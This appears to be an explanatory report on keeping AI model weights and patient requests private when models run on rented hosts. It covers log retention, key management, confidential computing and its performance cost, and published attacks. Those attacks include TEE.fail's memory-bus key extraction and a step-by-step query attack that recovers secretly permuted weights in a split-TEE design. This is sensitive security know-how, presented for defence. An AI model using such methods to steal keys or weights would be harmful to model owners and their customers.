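Keeping fewer records limits the damage even if every other control fails. At 210,000 requests a month, a log that is never deleted holds about 2.5 million requests after a year. Deleting each record after 30 days leaves about 210,000. Google's service can also log a random sample of requests, and a 10% sample combined with 30-day deletion would leave about 21,000. However, the firm would lose some evidence, since the request behind a clinic's complaint would probably not be in the sample.

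Deletion on the host's side is harder to check. Fireworks customers can delete a dataset themselves but have to rely on the company to delete checkpoints and traces. Microsoft customers who have permission to turn off storage for misuse checks can look up a setting called "ContentLogging", which should be "false". They can then notice if Microsoft approved the exemption but never applied it, though they still rely on Microsoft's software to obey the setting.

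Access records show who opened a file, which can help a company find a thief and prove in court that it tried to protect its secrets. These records are often incomplete by default. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says customers have to turn on records of who read data in the service that runs their models. IT Brief New Zealand describes the same default for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, where records of administrative changes are already on. With these default settings, a company could learn that an employee gave themselves access to conversations but not which ones they read.

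The records also need to identify the person behind each request. Bedrock's request log automatically includes the identity that made each call, but if 500 employees use one app, that identity may be the app's. The app can add a label for each employee, but those labels are only as reliable as the app. The firm should store its access records where the administrators whose actions they record can't edit them.

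The table compares these controls for stored weights and logs. The last column assumes the government serves its order on the host, since an order to the firm could cover everything the firm can open. None of the controls hides a running model from a host that controls the machine's memory. Hiding the model from such a host requires isolated hardware.

| Control | Outside attacker | Fellow customer | Host employee | Customer employee | Government with a lawful order |
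|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what one stolen login opens | Help only if the host separates customers properly | Help only if the host limits its own staff | Stop most unnecessary access | No effect |
| Key managed by the host | Protects stolen disks | Little effect | Protects disks from staff who handle them | No effect | No effect |
| Key managed by the customer | Blocks a thief who has only the encrypted file | Blocks the same, if each customer has a separate key | Blocks staff who can't use the decrypting service | Blocks staff without permission to use the key | Little effect unless the customer has already withdrawn access |
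| Key held outside the cloud | As above, and the customer can refuse each new use | As above | Blocks new uses that the customer refuses | As above | Host can produce only encrypted files, unless it has readable copies |
| Customer's own bucket with short-lived credentials | Limits how long a stolen credential works | Keeps the dataset out of shared storage | Ends access to the dataset after the job | No effect | Leaves the host with less to produce |
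| Private network | Blocks stolen credentials used elsewhere | Blocks direct connections from other customers | Little effect | Blocks access from unapproved networks | No effect |
| Redaction and early deletion | Leave less to steal | Leave less to read | Leave less to read, if the host deletes its copy too | Leave less to read | Leave less to produce, though a court can forbid further deletion |
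| Access records | Help to detect and trace a theft | Help if the host shares its records | Help if the host records its staff's access | Deter misuse and help to trace it | May reveal access, but do not prevent it |

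## Can a host run a model without being able to read it?

With confidential computing, the processor isolates and encrypts part of a machine's memory, so even an administrator who controls the operating system should not be able to read it. The host can then run a model without its staff being able to read the weights or requests, provided the hardware and the software inside the isolated area work as intended.

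### From isolated memory to a decrypted request

Suppose the clinical firm wants to run its adapter on a host's machine in this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the parts of such a system, which could work together like this:

1. The host starts an isolated virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.
2. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the fingerprint, and the result is an attestation.
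3. The firm's key service checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker and that the fingerprint matches software the firm has approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the key service releases the key to the adapter, and the isolated machine decrypts the adapter in its own memory.
5. A clinic's app checks the attestation too, then encrypts the patient's notes so that only the isolated machine can read them.
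6. The isolated machine decrypts the notes, runs the model and encrypts the summary before sending it back.

If the host secretly modifies the approved software to copy requests, the software's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. With an ordinary host, the firm has only a contract to prevent such copying.

The GPU is a separate chip and needs its own isolation, which NVIDIA has offered since the H100. The processor and the GPU exchange encrypted data, and each provides an attestation. Papers differ on whether data in the GPU's own memory are encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says they are. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says the GPU blocks access to this memory but does not encrypt it, which would explain why calculations inside the GPU hardly slow down.

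Isolation does not hide when messages arrive or how long they are, so a host could still try to infer a conversation's topic from its encrypted traffic.

### What each party still has to trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what each party controls and what it should never see. The table adapts that description to the clinical firm, which owns the adapter, and the clinics that use it.

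| Party | What it should not have | What the others trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical firm | The clinics' stored data and operating logs | Supply software that does not copy or leak requests |
| Clinics | Readable weights or their keys | Decide what to send and how long to keep the answers |
| Host | Readable weights, keys or memory | Start the machine correctly and keep it running |
| Operator of the key service | Control of the host's machines | Release keys only to approved software |

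A clinic that checks only the signature learns that some program is running in isolation. The clinic, or someone it trusts, has to examine the code and confirm that it matches the fingerprint to know what the program does with patients' notes. Otherwise, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the clinic still has to trust the model's owner. If the firm's approved software includes a debugging tool that sends traces containing the notes elsewhere, the attestation will still correctly show that the approved software is running.

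NVIDIA says its system does not protect against this kind of logging, flawed inference code, malicious software from the model's owner or a dishonest administrator of the key service. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal data indirectly, for example through timing. The host can still switch the machine off, so isolation does not guarantee that a clinic will get its summaries during a night shift.

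### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for a phone. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, even on Google's machines.

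In addition to isolation, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the system, so that a machine from elsewhere should not be able to join unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also promises to publish all the software for inspection and to let researchers test live machines. The company said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the early version had fewer.

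Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's own AI features. The service combines isolated machines on AMD processors with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Nobody can log in to the machines and run commands, even in an emergency. Relays run by other companies hide users' internet addresses, and a separate server checks that a device is allowed to use the service but doesn't pass on the user's identity.

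Google let outsiders verify less of its system than Apple promises for its own. In November 2025, Google's internal services checked the servers' attestations and gave approved servers a key. A user's device checked only that the server had this key. Google published fingerprints of the software, which show that a version exists but not what it does. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

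Google commissioned the security company NCC Group to review the design and selected components, and *Public Report* (2025) summarises the review's scope. The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

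Both systems serve the companies' own AI features, so the clinical firm could not upload its adapter to either. It would have to rent an isolated machine from a cloud provider and set up the key service itself, or use a specialist host that has done so.

### How much slower is it?

Recent measurements range from almost no slowdown to the loss of more than a third of a machine's capacity.

| GPU | Test | Loss of speed |
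|---|---|---|
| H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion weights at a fixed request rate | 15% and 17% |
| B200 | Large models on four or eight GPUs, well configured | 1.5–3% |
| B200 | One GPU with unmodified serving software | 35–39% |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300 | A large model at light load | 1% |
| B300 | Several models at heavy load | 13–28% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The smaller model's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15%. The paper gives 17.7% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. The first token also took 22% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one. If the firm spent $2,000 a month on GPUs, a 15% loss would raise the cost of the same work to about $2,350.

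Asad and Grunseid measured the B200 in confidential mode, and Yin and Wang measured the B300. Both pairs found that the GPU calculates at almost full speed and that most of the delay in inference on a single GPU comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. On the B300, multiplying large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but each encrypted transfer, however small, took about a third of a millisecond to set up. Ordinary serving software makes many small transfers and is designed to run several at once, which confidential mode prevents.

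Software changes can avoid much of this slowdown. In a test by Asad and Grunseid, the processor sent the GPU about 181 instructions for each step of an answer, and confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. A firm that switches on confidential mode without adjusting anything else may therefore overestimate how much it has to slow a model down.

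Using several GPUs creates another gap. On the B300, the host runs a program that sets up the connections between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that customers could not include this program in the attestation, so customers have to trust the host for that part. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential AI hosting and so has little to gain from reporting this.

### Attacks with a device in the memory slot

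In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack on the newest isolation technologies from Intel and AMD. They placed a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The device costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

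The attack exploits deterministic encryption, according to CyberInsider. Writing the same value to the same place in memory twice produces the same encrypted result. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching for these repetitions while a program used it. They obtained some of the keys that sign attestations, including keys from fully updated machines.

A stolen attestation key is worse than one stolen request. The researchers used such keys to pass NVIDIA's checks while running GPU work without any isolation. An attacker could do the same with an ordinary machine, and the firm's key service would then send that machine the key to the adapter.

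TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes once everything is in place. These requirements would stop most outside hackers but not a dishonest host, which owns the machine and installs its operating system. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the host. A large cloud with guards, cameras and thousands of identical machines is harder to attack in this way than a small host that rents space in someone else's data centre.

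Researchers had disclosed two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, a few weeks earlier. Both also need a device in the memory slot, but they work only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM's device costs about $50 and redirects memory addresses while the machine runs, so an attacker can replay or corrupt encrypted data.

Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail but said, as they had about the earlier attacks, that their products don't protect against attacks requiring physical access. This is a problem for owners of very valuable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need its two highest security levels, provided the isolated area withstands physical attacks.

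Some attacks need only software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp, which defeated one of AMD's protections in 2023, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. It also lists HyperTheft, which extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, so customers need to reject attestations from machines without those updates. Doing so would not have stopped TEE.fail, which worked on updated machines.

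Apple's additional checks could help here, because someone with a key stolen from an Intel processor would still need a second vendor's approval and an entry in Apple's ledger. Few businesses have the means to keep such a ledger, so most would have to trust what the host tells them about which machines it runs and who has access to them.

### The flaw inside NEAR AI's isolated software

On 8 November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, NEAR AI's serving software, to run commands on the company's server and move on to other parts of its infrastructure. The intruder did not attack the hardware. NEAR AI does not say whether the intruder read any requests in confidential mode.

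The isolation did not help because the intruder's commands ran inside it. The hardware blocks the host's operating system from reading the isolated memory, but SGLang has to read every request to answer it, and an intruder who controls SGLang can read whatever SGLang can.

Attestation might not have revealed the problem either. The fingerprint shows which software the machine loaded, and NEAR AI had approved the flawed version of SGLang. If an intruder later takes over the program without changing the files that the hardware measured, the fingerprint stays the same. NEAR AI publishes the code for its confidential service so that anyone can check what is running, but confirming that the service runs the published code is much easier than finding every flaw in that code.

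An intruder in this position could copy weights as well as requests. NEAR AI mainly offers open models, but the clinical firm's adapter would have been exposed on such a server. Isolation also covered only part of the service. On the same day, the intruder retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use it.

NEAR AI replaced its credentials, updated SGLang on all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. The company says it now examines the inference software as rigorously as the isolated area around it. The intrusion at Phala is weaker evidence of how well a complete setup works, because the server involved lacked some of Phala's usual protections.

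A host can limit the damage from a break-in by dividing the software inside the isolated area. Apple has a separate process read incoming network data, restarts shared inference software often and keeps the attested keys in another isolated machine. An intruder who exploits a flaw in one process has to break out of it before the next restart. By default, Google blocks data from leaving its system, including through logs and crash reports. These measures make theft harder, but at some point a program still has to hold the readable request and the weights together.

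### Splitting the work with an ordinary GPU

Some researchers propose using an isolated processor together with an ordinary GPU, which is cheaper and easier to find. The processor handles the readable text, and the GPU does the heavy multiplication on disguised numbers. Suppose the processor has to multiply a secret 7 by a weight of 3. It adds a random 100 and sends 107 to the GPU, which returns 321. The processor subtracts 300, the effect of the random number, and gets 21. For a whole table of weights W, secret data E and random mask M, the calculation is

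(E + M)W − MW = EW

The difficulty is finding MW cheaply. If the processor multiplies each new mask by the weights itself, it saves little work.

Disguising the numbers is essential. In Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), *SpliTEE*, an attacker who saw the undisguised numbers reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. After SpliTEE added random noise, the attacker did little better than someone guessing common words. SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as a system that did everything on the isolated processor. But the tests used models with only 3 and 4 billion weights, and the stated privacy guarantee does not cover the total information exposed to the GPU across all the layers and tokens of an answer. The researchers say that covering the total would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

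*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system, Talaria, which also keeps the weights from the customer. It reduced the share of prompt tokens that an attack could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34% without changing the model's answers. Talaria is designed for a host that follows the procedure correctly and does no more than inspect the data it receives.

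Some split designs save computation by preparing a small set of masks and their effects in advance, then mixing them in new proportions each time. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke this kind of design. They attacked a version of TransLinkGuard, which lets a company put its model on a customer's machine with the weights in a secret order. The attacker is the customer, who controls everything except the isolated area.

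The attacker first sends inputs of all zeros, so that only the mask comes back. If the system creates each mask by mixing 10 prepared masks, about 10 such results are enough to build a filter that removes every mask it can produce. The attacker then sends inputs with a single 1, changing its position each time, and sees where the 1 ends up, which reveals the secret order. In simulations, one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about 14,300 queries and 6 minutes, and one layer of a 405-billion-weight model took 101 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours.

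Using more prepared masks slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Calculating a new mask's effect each time would have stopped it, but was 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the user would have waited 187 seconds for the first token instead of 3.6. The thief's copy, which needed no protection, ran 13 times as fast as the protected original.

Saini and colleagues did not attack Talaria, but it appears to have a related weakness. As Huang and colleagues describe it, Talaria makes every mask by mixing lists from a fixed set that the host knows. The host could use these lists to filter out the masks and see part of the hidden data. Talaria could prevent this by using as many lists as there are numbers in each token's representation, but the customer could then calculate the weights. The 1.34% result comes from an older attack that was not designed for these masks, so it doesn't show how well Talaria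 would resist one that was. SpliTEE adds noise in every direction, which such a filter can't remove.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a trusted processor, because the host would never decrypt the request. A related method, secure multiparty computation, divides the data among several servers so no single server can read it. Both are still very slow for large models. PUMA, a three-server system that Ye Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model. At that speed, a 500-token summary would take nearly 42 hours.

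Faster systems may follow, but in 2026 the SpliTEE and Talaria papers still rejected these methods as too computationally demanding. Batan Arachchige and colleagues add that the methods often require changes to the model and leave some of the computation unprotected. Such methods may suit a small classifier that runs overnight better than a chatbot.

### Running an open model on one's own machines

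A company that runs the model itself does not need to hide anything from a host. For the clinical firm's 8-billion-weight model, the $6,950 machine that Dragos suggests would cost about $190 a month over three years. If an engineer who costs $600 a day spends two days a month looking after it, the total is about $1,400 a month, compared with the $2,000 the firm might pay a host. A second machine in case the first fails would add $190.

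One of the largest models, with a trillion weights, takes up 2 TB, and eight B300 GPUs together have only slightly more memory than that. A server with eight of these GPUs costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a company has to pay even if it uses the server for only a few hours a day. Rounding the weights to four bits would reduce the model to 500 GB, but might make its answers worse.

The company also gives up the best closed models. How much this matters depends on the work. A clinic may need only a small model fine-tuned on 30,000 good summaries to write its notes, while a company that wants an agent to write complex software may notice the difference every day. The company could send only its least sensitive requests to a closed model, but someone would have to identify those requests correctly.

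Owning the machine does not make its software safer. Anyone running the same version of SGLang as NEAR AI was presumably exposed to the same flaw, and a clinic without security staff might take months to install the update. DeepSeek controlled its own database and still left it open to the internet. If the clinical firm connects its server to the internet with a weak password, an intruder could take the adapter, the patient notes and the logs from that server. The firm can reduce this risk by allowing connections only from its own network and keeping the training data on another machine.

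Confidential computing also lets the maker of a closed model send encrypted weights to an isolated area on the customer's own machine. In NVIDIA's version, the maker's key service checks the attestation before releasing the key. The prompts stay with the customer, who should not be able to read the weights. But the customer has the machine in its own building and controls its operating system, which is all the access TEE.fail requires. A maker would have good reason to offer this to a hospital it trusts but not to a competitor.
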